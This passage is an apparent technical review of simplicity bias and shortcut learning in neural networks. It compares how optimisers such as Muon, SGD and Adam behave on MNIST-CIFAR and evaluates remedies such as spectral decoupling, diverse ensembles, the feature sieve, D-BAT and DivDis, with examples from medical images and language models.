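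Dragutinović and colleagues also found a drawback to losing the bias. They trained a network to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, but showed it only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, the network learned one shared rule and handled all the combinations. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the combinations it had seen but did poorly on the others.

### When Muon makes no difference

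Yunis (2026) reports in the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that Muon did not lead a network to use the vehicles in the original MNIST-CIFAR task. Yunis trained a small four-layer fully connected network on images in which the digit and vehicle always agreed, then tested it with either the digits or the vehicles exchanged between the classes.

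The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| Experiment | Agreement of the two features in training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, slabs | 100% | Shuffle the simplest feature | No difference between SGD, Adam and RMSProp |
| Vasudeva and colleagues, digits and vehicles | 95% | Worst group, also with a new last layer | Adam better than SGD |
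| Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, digits and vehicles | 95% | Worst group, also with a new last layer | Muon better than SGD and finally level with Adam |
| Dragutinović and colleagues, digits and pixels | 100% | Conflicting features | Depends on the brightness of the pixel |
| Yunis, digits and vehicles | 100% | Exchange one half between the classes | Muon does not use the vehicles |

The most important difference is probably how often the features agree. The optimiser can affect how quickly the network learns from the conflicting images when agreement is 95%, but at 100% there are no conflicting images. The tests also differ. Exchanging the halves detects only changes in the predicted class, so it would miss information about vehicles that a new last layer could use. Yunis also used a fully connected network, which has more difficulty recognising vehicles than a ResNet does.

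The simplest version of gradient starvation does not easily explain Yunis's result. Once a network has fitted the digits, the gradients shrink, but Muon rescales them to full size. Small gradients alone should therefore not stop Muon from learning the vehicles. However, rescaling can only strengthen patterns already in the gradient, and it strengthens noise too. If a vehicle detector needs several units to develop together, the early gradient may contain no clear pattern for it. Muon's failure to learn the vehicles therefore does not establish that the network prefers the simplest function.

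Batch size may matter as well. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that the noise from small batches can restore learning in stages. Without noise, Muon ignores the size of a signal $a$ and uses only its sign. If the signal comes with random noise of standard deviation $s$, the average step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(a+\xi)]=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)$$

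where $\xi$ is the noise and erf is the error function, which is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small. With $s=1$, signals of 0.5 and 0.05 produce average steps of 0.38 and 0.04. The stronger feature again learns almost ten times as fast.

Their derivation covers networks without activation functions and a simplified form of noise. In experiments on vision and language models, smaller batches also gave representations with a lower effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the activations occupy. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained on the digits and vehicles in batches of 2,048 images, and Muon should come closer to learning features in parallel at that size.

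Effective rank is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because a network can use many directions in its representation without using the complex feature, or rely on that feature through only a few. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports an average effective rank of 6.88 for a vision transformer trained with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. Adam had the lowest rank but did better than SGD in the tests with digits and vehicles.

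### Starting from the complex feature

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by first training a network on data that contained only 7-slabs. They then mixed its weights with those of an untrained network:

$$M_\alpha=\alpha\,M_{\text{slab}}+(1-\alpha)\,M_{\text{random}}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the network is untrained, and at $\alpha=1$ it has fully learned the slabs. Before any further training, accuracy on the slab data rose steadily with $\alpha$. Shah and colleagues then trained the mixed networks on data with one linear coordinate and many 7-slabs. Starting from weights that already used the slabs reduced the simplicity bias somewhat but did not remove it.

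One explanation predicts that the network would keep using the slabs, and the other predicts that it would return to the linear coordinate, so the partial effect fully fits neither. The test also usually increases the size of the starting weights, because trained weights tend to be larger than untrained ones, and larger starting weights can themselves weaken the bias.

The result suggests that pretraining can protect a complex feature if the network learns the feature before the shortcut appears in its training data, but later training may weaken this protection. This fits the Waterbirds results, in which networks got most of their ability to recognise birds from ImageNet. Pretraining can also change which optimiser works best. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with few examples of some classes. Muon did best on the rare classes when the networks started from random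 weights, but Adam did best when they started from ImageNet weights.

### Longer training, larger networks and more data

Longer training did not remove the bias when the digit was fully reliable. Shah and colleagues' stopping rule left open whether their networks would have used the photographs later. Yunis typically trained for 2,000 passes through the data, and after ordinary training, exchanging the digits still produced nearly 100% error. This largely settles the question, at least for a small fully connected network. In other tasks, the stopping point can change the result. In the pixel experiment, the SGD network relied on the handwriting at first and began to use the pixel later. Muon's lead over Adam on digits and vehicles also disappeared with more training. Optimisers therefore need to be compared over the whole course of training or at the same loss.

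Making networks wider has not helped much either. In Shah and colleagues' test with a noisy linear coordinate, increasing the width from 100 to 300 units changed test accuracy by less than one percentage point, leaving it below 95%. Yunis compared ten ordinary networks with one network four times as wide, which had more weights than the ten together. A linear probe on a related image task, which the networks had not trained on, reached 29.8% with the ten networks' combined activations and 25.1% with the wide network's. The ten networks evidently learned useful features that the wide one did not. Separately trained networks can still all learn the same shortcut, so this result does not show that they would learn the complex feature in MNIST-CIFAR.

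The effect of depth depends on the optimiser. In a network without activation functions, gradient descent changes $\theta$ at a rate proportional to $\theta^{2-2/L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. At $\theta=0.01$, this factor is 0.01 for two layers and 0.001 for four, so adding layers holds back weak features more strongly. With Muon and no noise, adding layers brings the features' learning times closer together. If one feature's target is nine times another's, the larger takes three times as long to learn with two layers but only 1.7 times as long with four. Jacobs and Burkholz find that with enough noise, depth again increases the separation. Experimental results are mixed. On coloured digits, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found that four-layer networks learned the rare combinations of digit and colour sooner than two-layer ones, both with the simplified Muon and with a form of gradient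 descent that fixes the overall size of each step. Adding a second hidden layer made no difference on Shah and colleagues' slabs, while Hermann and colleagues found that depth increased the preference for the more available feature.

On the compression account, more data should help only if the complex feature predicts the label better. Vasudeva and colleagues' three clusters can be used to test this. With the centres given above and a spread of 0.1, the vertical line misclassifies about 0.6% of points and the best bent boundary about 0.06%, so a large enough sample should favour the bent boundary. But gradient descent kept the vertical line even in a simulation that used exact averages over unlimited data. The comparison is imperfect because the compression account is about bits, which the simulation's loss does not measure. Still, the simulation shows that gradient descent can keep a simpler,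 less accurate rule even with plentiful data.

### Which explanation the comparisons favour

In the experiments at 95% agreement, changing only the optimiser changed how much the networks learned about the vehicles. An explanation based on random weights alone does not predict this, so the results favour one that includes the course of training. The three-cluster proof supports the same conclusion and identifies unequal growth rates as a cause. However, changing the optimiser alters both the growth rates and the end point that training tends to reach, so these experiments do not separate their effects.

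The results at 100% agreement fit both explanations more easily, since under both, a network should rely on a digit that fits every label. Muon's failure on MNIST-CIFAR counts against the idea that small gradients alone cause the neglect, but it doesn't show whether the vehicle detector is hard to start learning or the network's design favours the digit rule.

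## Methods that make a network use the complex feature

When the digit predicts every training label, using the photograph as well can hardly lower the training loss, whichever optimiser is used. Researchers have therefore changed the loss or the training procedure to make networks use the photograph. One method retrains the last layer on labelled images in which the shortcut fails, so someone must already know what the shortcut is. Other methods need only the original training set, or that set plus unlabelled images from the new conditions. For each of these, it matters whether anyone had to specify, at any stage, which feature was wanted.

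### Penalising large logits

Spectral decoupling, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. In a two-class problem with a single score $\hat y$ and a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the loss for each example is

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-y\hat y}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\hat y^2$$

As the score grows in the correct direction, the first term falls and the second rises, so their sum is smallest at an intermediate score. With $\lambda=0.1$, that score is about 1.63, which gives the correct label a probability of 84%.

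Pezeshki and colleagues derived the penalty from their idealised wide network. They give each example a variable $\alpha_i$ that, at the end of training, equals the example's error signal. Under weight decay, the equation for $\alpha_i$ contains a matrix that mixes the examples according to the features they share, and this mixing lets a strong feature starve a weak one. Under the new penalty the matrix cancels, which leaves

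$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt}=\eta\left(\ln\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}-\frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

Each example then approaches the best score independently of the others.

On the two crescents with a narrow gap between them, a network trained with this penalty learned the curved boundary that ordinary training had missed. This is probably because, with the penalty, all points should get scores of the same size. If the score depended only on the horizontal coordinate, it would have to change very steeply at the gap to give points near it scores as large as those of distant points. A curved boundary leaves more room for the score to change.

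When the digit is always right, however, a network can reach the lowest possible loss without using the photograph, by giving every image with a one a score of +1.63 and every image with a zero a score of −1.63. The penalty might still change the course of training, but the loss does not favour a network that uses both halves. The penalty made no difference when Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks with it on the four-part collages. The best scores were 99.1% on the MNIST test and between 49.8% and 50.7% on the other three. Dropout at its best rate did slightly better on those three tests, with about 53% to 55%.

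The penalty did much better when the shortcut was imperfect. Pezeshki and colleagues used handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the environment, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. Both networks still followed colour when it was the only cue, and were right on just 9.4% of blank images that showed only the colour. But the network trained with the penalty was much less confident on these images, so when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour.

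Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty on the test environment, which they warn is not possible in general. With the penalty, the network classified only 70.0% of the training images correctly, while colour alone would have given an accuracy of between 80% and 90%. Tuning on images like those in training would therefore have ruled out the setting they chose.

On CelebA, they also tested a variant that pulls the logits towards a chosen value instead of zero. Each of the two classes has its own value and strength, so there were four numbers to tune. Accuracy on the rare pictures of blond men rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, and average accuracy fell by three points.

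### Many networks with dissimilar gradients

Instead of looking for one network that uses every feature, Teney and colleagues train many at once and penalise them for being alike. They compare networks by their input gradients. An input gradient lists how much a network's top score would change if each input value changed slightly, so it shows which parts of the image the network is using. The objective is

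$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(x_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(x_k)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(g_i)$ is the ordinary loss of network $i$, and $x_k$ is a training example.

Suppose two linear classifiers each take a digit signal and a photograph signal as inputs. In the training images, both signals are +1 for trucks and −1 for automobiles. If both classifiers have the gradient $(2,0)$, they use only the digit, and the dot product of their gradients is 4. If one has $(2,0)$ and the other $(0,2)$, the dot product is zero. Both pairs give the same scores on every training image, so they have the same ordinary loss, but the second pair has a lower penalty. On an image that combines the digit 1 with an automobile, the second pair's scores are +2 and −2.

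On the collages, some networks in every collection learned to use each of the four blocks. The table gives the accuracy of the best network for each block, averaged over five runs, and the accuracy of a network trained on collages in which only that block was informative:

| Block | 8 networks | 32 networks | 96 networks | Only this block informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
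| SVHN | 82.1% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 59.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.8% | 61.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

This is a clear success, since 32 ordinary networks had stayed near 50% on everything except the digit, and the method used no data beyond the training set. But it took many networks to find the harder blocks, and more networks used MNIST or Fashion-MNIST than the other two. One reason may be that two networks can have dissimilar gradients while using different pixels of the same digit. Teney and colleagues warn that in a very large collection, several networks might each learn a different fragment of the intended rule. The method also doesn't guarantee that any collection contains a good network.

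The figures also depend on knowing which network to pick. Teney and colleagues chose the best one for each block by its test accuracy, and they acknowledge that the results assume a perfect choice. Pagliardini and colleagues also object to the version for photographs, in which all the classifiers share one fixed feature extractor. If the extractor has discarded a feature, no classifier can recover it.

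### Erasing what the early layers make easy to read

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, try to remove the simple feature from inside a single network. They assume that simple features appear in the early layers and then spread through the later ones, where they crowd out anything more complex. Their method attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternates between two steps:

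1. The main network trains as usual. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate layer, but its gradients do not flow back into the main network, so it can use only what is already there.
2. After a set number of batches, the auxiliary network is frozen, and the layers below it change so that its predictions become uninformative.

The second step minimises a forgetting loss, the cross-entropy between the auxiliary prediction and equal probabilities for all classes. With two classes and a probability $p$ for one of them, this is

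$$-\tfrac12\ln p-\tfrac12\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is 2.31 when the auxiliary network is 99% sure and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when $p$ is one half. An auxiliary network that is small or attached early can find only simple features, so its size and position determine which features the method erases.

On digits joined to photographs of automobiles and trucks, erasing the simple feature stopped the network from using the digit but did little to make it learn the complex feature, the vehicle. With the photographs shuffled, accuracy was 48.93%, about chance. With the digits shuffled, it was 62.37%, with a spread of 4.62 points, compared with 58.14% after ordinary training. The gain is slightly smaller than the spread, and even 62.37% is far below the 95.4% that GoogLeNet reached on the vehicles alone. On digits with a colour that revealed the label, the same method made the network switch almost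 completely from colour to shape, and accuracy was 99.54% with the colours shuffled. The complex feature in that test was only the difference between a zero and a one.

Linear probes gave more encouraging results. In the ordinary network, a probe could identify the vehicle to some extent from the early layers, but less well from the later ones. With the sieve, the later layers contained more information about the vehicle.

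As Tiwari and Shenoy write, they used no prior knowledge of which feature was simple or complex during training. However, they used validation images with shuffled digits to choose the settings that gave the 62.37% result, so someone had to specify which feature was wanted. When they shuffled the photographs in the validation images instead, the chosen network used the digit. They present this as an advantage, because a small vetted dataset can steer the method towards either feature.

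They did test the sieve without such data on Biased Activity Recognition, a set of photographs where the background predicts the activity in training but changes at test time. When settings were chosen on photographs like those in training, the sieve reached 65.75% accuracy and ordinary training reached 35.32%. Choosing settings on photographs with the new backgrounds raised these figures to 72.08% and 51.85%. The comparison overstates the sieve's advantage, however, because Teney and colleagues got 62.0% on the same data by ordinary training of a small classifier on top of a larger pretrained network.

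### Barring the directions that earlier networks used

Yunis works with the weights and trains one network after another on the same images. The method splits each weight matrix into patterns with singular values, as Muon does with gradients. Each pattern responds to one direction in the layer's input. Yunis takes the strongest patterns to be the features that the network relies on most, and proceeds as follows:

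1. Train a network normally.
2. In every weight matrix except the last layer's, find the three patterns with the largest singular values and record their input directions.
3. Start again from new random weights and train on the same images, but keep the weights from using any recorded direction.
4. Add the new network's top three directions to the list, and repeat.

To enforce the third step, Yunis removes the part of each gradient $G$ that lies along the recorded directions. If these are the columns of a matrix $V$, the gradient becomes

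$$G\,(I-VV^{\top})$$

and the weights go through the same operation. If the recorded direction is $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and one row of the gradient is $(1,\,0)$, the row becomes $(0.64,\,-0.48)$, which is at right angles to the recorded direction.

Yunis ran up to 50 rounds on MNIST-CIFAR, using a four-layer fully connected network with 256 units in each hidden layer. By the fiftieth round, the list contained 147 of the 256 input directions of a middle layer. Yunis tested each network by swapping either the digits or the vehicles between the classes. A network that uses only the digit gets every image wrong when the digits are swapped and none wrong when the vehicles are.

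In the early rounds, the networks behaved in this way. Later, the error with exchanged digits fell below 50%, and the error with exchanged vehicles rose from near zero to well above 50%, so the late networks followed the vehicle more often than the digit. The change was gradual. In the first round, the two strongest patterns in the first layer were digit detectors. In the middle rounds, the networks used finer and finer details of the digits, and turned to the vehicles only when the digits had little left to use.

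The text of the thesis and the caption of the figure disagree about these results. The error with exchanged vehicles in late rounds is above 70% according to the text, but 60% and above according to the caption. The error on ordinary validation images rises over the rounds according to the text, but falls according to the caption. The text is almost certainly right about the validation error. Suppose that a network from a late round ignored the digit and recognised the vehicle with accuracy $A$. Its error would be $1-A$ on ordinary images and $A$ with the vehicles exchanged. If the error with exchanged vehicles is 60% to 70%, the error on ordinary images is 30% to 40%, much higher than for a network that uses the digit. The caption also attributes the change to the growing complexity of the task, which would raise the error.

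The late networks still made almost no errors on the training images, so they must have memorised many of them. Part of the weakness may come from the type of network. Teney and colleagues' fully connected network reached only 68.7% when only the CIFAR-10 block was informative, although their images had a different layout.

Two controls did not produce the effect. When Yunis treated each weight matrix as a single vector and barred that vector's direction, the networks kept using the digit. The Muon optimizer did not help either.

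Yunis also joined the middle-layer activations of five networks and trained a linear probe on them to tell cars from trucks. The probe's accuracy was 0.651 ± 0.005 for networks from early rounds and 0.693 ± 0.039 for networks from late rounds. Yunis calls the difference significant, but the spread of the late result is nearly as large as the gap of 0.042. The early result is also well above chance, even though those networks classified images by the digit, and Yunis gives no result for untrained networks as a baseline. The test with exchanged halves is much better evidence that the method worked.

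### Larger image networks and language models

The projection method made little difference in larger image networks. Yunis trained ten ResNet-18 networks in sequence on ten classes of ImageNet, then used a linear probe on their combined activations to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The probe reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The projected networks' activations were also about as similar to one another as those of the independent networks. Yunis suspects that each new network learned the same features again in rearranged form, since two directions can be at right angles and still carry the same information.

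Yunis then penalised the similarity of the activations directly. Let $K_{ij}$ measure how alike the new network's activations are for images $i$ and $j$, after centring, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for a randomly chosen earlier network. The usual measure, linear centred kernel alignment, is

$$\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

It equals 1 if both networks represent the same pairs of images as similar, regardless of how each network arranges its units. (The thesis's formula orders the matrices in a way that would compare units instead of images.) Adding this quantity to the loss raised the probe's accuracy to 35.7%. The spread was 0.3 points, so chance does not explain the gain, though Yunis had searched for the best layers and penalty strength.

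That is evidence of more varied features, but the penalty may not work on MNIST-CIFAR. Suppose one network's activations contain only the class of the digit and another's contain only the class of the vehicle. The two classes always agree in training, so both networks represent the same pairs of images as alike and the measure is 1. The penalty could separate these networks only through differences within a class, such as the model of the truck or the slant of the digit 1.

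In language modelling, nothing that Yunis tried gave a clear improvement. The models learned to predict the next word in simple children's stories, and Yunis tested ensembles of six on Simple English Wikipedia. The measure was cross-entropy, for which lower is better:

| Ensemble | Cross-entropy on the new text |
|---|---|
| Different random starts only | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Penalty on similar activations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
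| Reward for different outputs, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on earlier models' errors | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight where earlier models were uncertain | 7.65 |

The best figures are 0.03 lower than the first, with a spread of 0.02 or 0.03, and Yunis had tuned each method. The penalty on activations made the models' activations less alike, but the gradients of their prediction losses stayed as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions. Rewarding different outputs avoids that problem, but it also pushes a model to disagree with the earlier models when they are right.

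### Disagreement on unlabelled images

Two networks that fit MNIST-CIFAR perfectly give the same answer on every training image, so a penalty on those answers cannot make them use different halves of the image. Their answers can differ on images that pair a one with an automobile, a combination absent from the training set. Two groups therefore proposed collecting unlabeled images from the new conditions and training models to disagree on them.

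Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT. They train a first model $h_1$ as usual and then a second model $h_2$, which has to fit the training labels while avoiding agreement with $h_1$ on the unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

$$-\ln\big(p_1(\text{truck})\,p_2(\text{automobile})+p_1(\text{automobile})\,p_2(\text{truck})\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random. Suppose the first model uses the digit and is 99% sure that a one beside an automobile is a truck. If the second model gives the same answer with the same confidence, the sum is 0.0198 and the penalty is 3.92. If it is undecided, the penalty is 0.69. If it is 99% sure of "automobile", the penalty is 0.02.

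In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train all their models together, as several output layers, or heads, on one shared feature extractor. They minimise the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images. A head that always contradicted another would still depend on the same feature, and the mutual information would be as high as for an exact copy. Another loss term keeps the proportions of the predicted classes close to a chosen value, which stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

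Both methods suit the combined images unusually well. If a rule depends only on which digit and which vehicle are present, the training set fixes its answer for the two combinations in which the halves agree. That leaves two conflicting combinations and so four possible rules. The table compares each of them with a first model that uses the digit. The penalties assume 99% confidence, the mutual information assumes definite answers, and the last two columns assume that all four combinations are equally common:

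| Rule of the second model | D-BAT penalty, conflicting images | D-BAT penalty, all images | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0.69 |
| Follow the vehicle | 0.02 | 1.97 | 0 |
| "Truck" whenever the halves conflict | 1.97 | 2.95 | 0.22 |
| "Automobile" whenever the halves conflict | 1.97 | 2.95 | 0.22 |

Every column favours the vehicle rule. When the unlabelled set includes images like those in training, the D-BAT penalty also pushes the second model away from correct answers. Mutual information does not have this problem when the digit and the vehicle are unrelated in the unlabelled images. But if the halves always agreed in those images too, all four rules would give the same answers, and neither method could distinguish them.

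Lee and colleagues tested their method, DivDis, on MNIST-CIFAR. The digit always predicted the label in the training images, but the two halves were unrelated in the unlabelled images. The better of DivDis's two heads reached over 75% accuracy on the new images, while ordinary training and two methods designed for partly reliable shortcuts did no better than 50%. The DivDis result is still well below 95%, perhaps because real images allow many more rules than the four in the table. Maps of the pixels that influenced each head showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

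On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training, the better DivDis head reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and Lee and colleagues' own implementation of Teney and colleagues' gradient method reached 33.4%. The comparison with the gradient method is hardly fair, because all the methods were limited to two models and Teney and colleagues had found that the gradient method benefits from many more.

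DivDis did worse when the shortcut was only partly reliable. On ordinary CelebA data, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while a method that gives extra weight to misclassified training examples reached 81.1%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the heads will not differ if only one function can achieve a low training loss. When the training set contains some exceptions to the shortcut, a method that uses the labels of those exceptions can do better than one that looks for alternatives.

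Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate D-BAT on points in a plane, where the simplest boundary between the classes is a vertical line. The second model learned a more complicated boundary that used the other coordinate. They made the unlabelled points by adversarially perturbing the training points, so D-BAT does not always need new data. They assume, however, that some function is best both on the training data and under the new conditions. If so, the first model's error under the new conditions cannot exceed its largest possible disagreement with another model that fits the training data equally well. For example, suppose the first model classifies images by their digit, and the digit and vehicle are unrelated in the new images. A model that classifies by vehicle disagrees with it on half of them, which shows without any labels that the first model's error could be 50%.

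### Why the data cannot choose

None of these methods can get around the fact that the training data fits more than one task. Suppose one person wants to classify digits and another wants to classify vehicles, and both use the MNIST-CIFAR training set. The images and labels are identical, so any training method gives both people the same network. When an image shows a 1 beside an automobile, any answer that is right for one person is wrong for the other. If the network is right on 90% of such images for the person who wants vehicles, it is right on 10% for the person who wants digits. Teney and colleagues make the same point about the activity photographs, whose labels would work equally well for recognising places.

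Lee and colleagues describe the problem using the set of functions whose loss on the training distribution is at most some small $\varepsilon$. For the combined images, this set contains both the digit rule and the vehicle rule even when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Adding more images of the same kind eliminates neither rule, and both do equally well on ordinary validation images. Unlabelled images from the new conditions show where the two rules disagree but not which one is right.

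In the experiments, information about the intended feature came in somewhere other than the training labels:

| Method | What identified the intended feature |
|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling, coloured digits | Settings tuned on the test environment |
| Dissimilar gradients, collages | The best network for each block, chosen by test accuracy |
| Feature sieve, digits and vehicles | Settings chosen on labelled images with shuffled digits |
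| Projection, MNIST-CIFAR | The experimenter's test with exchanged halves |
| DivDis | A few labels from the new conditions, or a person's inspection |

With the projection method, ordinary validation can lead to choosing the wrong network. The networks from late rounds use the vehicle but have a higher error on images like those in training, so selecting a round by that error would keep the first network, which uses the digit.

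Choosing between two heads can take very few labels. Lee and colleagues pick the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most and have someone label those. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to identify the better head. Labelling random images is substantially less efficient, because some of the labels go to images that contain no conflict. On the altered Waterbirds and CelebA data, DivDis with four labels did better than two retraining methods with 128.

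A person can also choose a model without new labels, by looking at which part of an image each model uses and deciding which part should matter. The remaining option is to assume something, for example that the simpler of two features is the shortcut. Teney and colleagues report that some researchers on language tasks have treated any simple correlation in a dataset as suspect. Teney and colleagues consider such rules useful at times but never universal. In the MNIST-CIFAR tests, assuming that the simpler feature is the shortcut would be wrong for someone who wanted to classify the digits.

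Pezeshki and colleagues reply that a network should have both features available, whichever turns out to be right. In their chess-book example, the network would learn to play chess as well as to follow the arrows. Having both helps when the simple feature is missing from new data, since a network that has learned chess can still find a move without arrows. But when the arrows point to bad moves, the network also needs a way to choose between following them and playing chess on its own.

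Even then, a pair of models can show that the halves of an image conflict, whereas a single network may stay fully confident, as the networks in the 2020 experiment did. If one model is 99% sure of "truck" and the other 99% sure of "automobile", their average is 50% for each class, which signals that a person should check the image. Pagliardini and colleagues designed D-BAT partly for this purpose.

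## Whether the result holds for natural images, language models and learned goals

Shah and colleagues built the combined images so that the digit was simple and always predicted the label. Simplicity bias explains failures in practice only if three more things are true: natural shortcuts are simpler than the features people want a model to use, they predict the label in nearly every training example, and models then ignore the other features. One of these conditions can hold without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

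### Hospital marks and tissue slides

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. A network could also identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the frame. Pneumonia was much more common in one system's X-rays than in the others', so the source of an X-ray helped predict the diagnosis. In several comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images.

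A marker is probably simpler to detect than the faint shadows of pneumonia, as it must be for the argument to apply. But it was not a reliable sign of pneumonia, because every hospital also had many patients without the disease. A network that used only the marker would keep making mistakes in training, and correcting them would push it toward learning the shadows too. The harm in this case came from a network that relied partly on a shortcut.

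Microscope images of tissue allow a closer test because researchers can remove the suspected feature and retrain the network. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses about 77,000 images of colorectal tissue in 14 classes. It also uses pictures of fabrics and ground surfaces, and a set that mixes real photographs with AI-generated ones. In all of these, the class depends more on fine detail spread across the picture than on an object's outline.

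The researchers split each image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness and colour, such as shading, and high frequencies describe fine detail. They removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images, a few at a time, and trained a network from scratch at each step. To find out which frequencies each trained network relied on, they deleted one narrow band at a time from the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell.

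A ResNet-50 trained on complete tissue images reached 84% accuracy. Removing the low frequencies raised accuracy to 88%, and the largest gain on any texture task was about 10%. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%, with a spread of 0.3. Networks trained on complete images depended heavily on the lowest frequency band, which accounted for 24% of accuracy on tissue and 28% on ground surfaces. When the researchers shrank the images from 224 to 56 pixels a side, these shares rose to 35% and 47%.

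The complete images contain everything in the reduced ones, so a network trained on them could have done at least as well by ignoring the low frequencies. Shah and colleagues had found such a loss of accuracy only in synthetic data, and Şirin and colleagues present their result as the first evidence of it in real data. They call the low frequencies a shortcut. The term usually refers to a feature that works well on ordinary test images, but their definition deliberately includes features that lower accuracy on those images too.

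Two details make the result less clear. First, low frequencies carry most of the energy in an image, so deleting the lowest band changes a picture more than deleting a high one, and some of the measured reliance may reflect the size of that change. Second, the researchers rescaled the pixel values separately for each reduced version of the data. If the low frequencies had supplied 90% of the variance, removing them and rescaling would multiply the contrast of the remaining detail by about 3.2 (the square root of 10). Rescaling therefore made the fine detail easier for the network to use at the same time as the low frequencies disappeared. Raising the contrast of the fine detail without removing anything would show which change raised the accuracy.

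Changed conditions had a larger effect. Artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, lowered accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, and training without the low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Blurring, which removes fine detail, did little harm to networks trained on complete images. For galaxy and satellite images, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy by about 1% on ordinary test images but raised it by 3% to 7% on corrupted ones.

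### Frequencies that identify a class

Low frequencies are not always the easiest feature to learn. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) generated images in four classes, one of which contained frequencies from only a single band. ResNet-18 learned that class first whether the band was the lowest or the highest. This suggests that classifiers first learn the frequencies that most clearly set a class apart.

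Wang and colleagues then looked for such frequencies in photographs of ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they deleted one frequency at a time and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most, and filtered the whole test set so that only these remained. If the network still recognises the class, those frequencies are enough to identify it. If the network also gives that label to many filtered pictures of other things, the frequencies lead it to predict the label whatever the picture shows. They call frequencies that meet both conditions a frequency shortcut.

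| Network | Class | Class recognised from 5% of frequencies | Other pictures given the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18, trained with altered textures | Siamese cat | 98% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Zebra | 16% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Airliner | 54% | 22.0% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 70% | 42.0% |

The larger ResNet relied less on the zebra frequencies but had a new shortcut for airliners. Altering the textures in the training pictures, which should encourage a network to use shape, produced a shortcut for Siamese cats. AutoAugment, another method of altering the training data, reduced the shortcuts for zebras and ships. A vision transformer, a different type of network, recognised 92% of the container ships from frequencies selected using a ResNet-18. This suggests that the shortcut depends partly on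 the photographs.

A small set of frequencies is often enough for ResNet-18 to identify a zebra, but the other 95% also affect its answers. On complete photographs, it recognised 96% of the zebras and mislabelled only one of the 450 other pictures as a zebra. On the filtered pictures, it made that mistake 53 times.

Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on drawings, sculptures and toys of related objects. ResNet-18 labelled only two of 70 horses as zebras, which counted as a failure to recognise a similar shape without stripes. But stripes are a good way to tell zebras from horses. The researchers argue that a shortcut can also create an illusion of generalisation when it is still present in the new pictures. ResNet-18 did better than average on fishing vessels, which share textures with container ships. Tabby cats were meant to show the same effect for shape, but five of the six networks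 did worse on them than on the average class.

### Text before and after fine-tuning

Language models usually learn in at least two stages. Pretraining teaches them to predict words in a large collection of text, and fine-tuning trains them further on a narrower task. A model can pick up a shortcut in either stage.

Early evidence came from models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on pairs such as "The judge was thanked by the clerk" and "The judge thanked the clerk". BERT usually answered that the first sentence implied the second, because they shared nearly all their words. Word overlap is a simpler cue than grammar, and it gave the right answer for most high-overlap pairs in the fine-tuning data.

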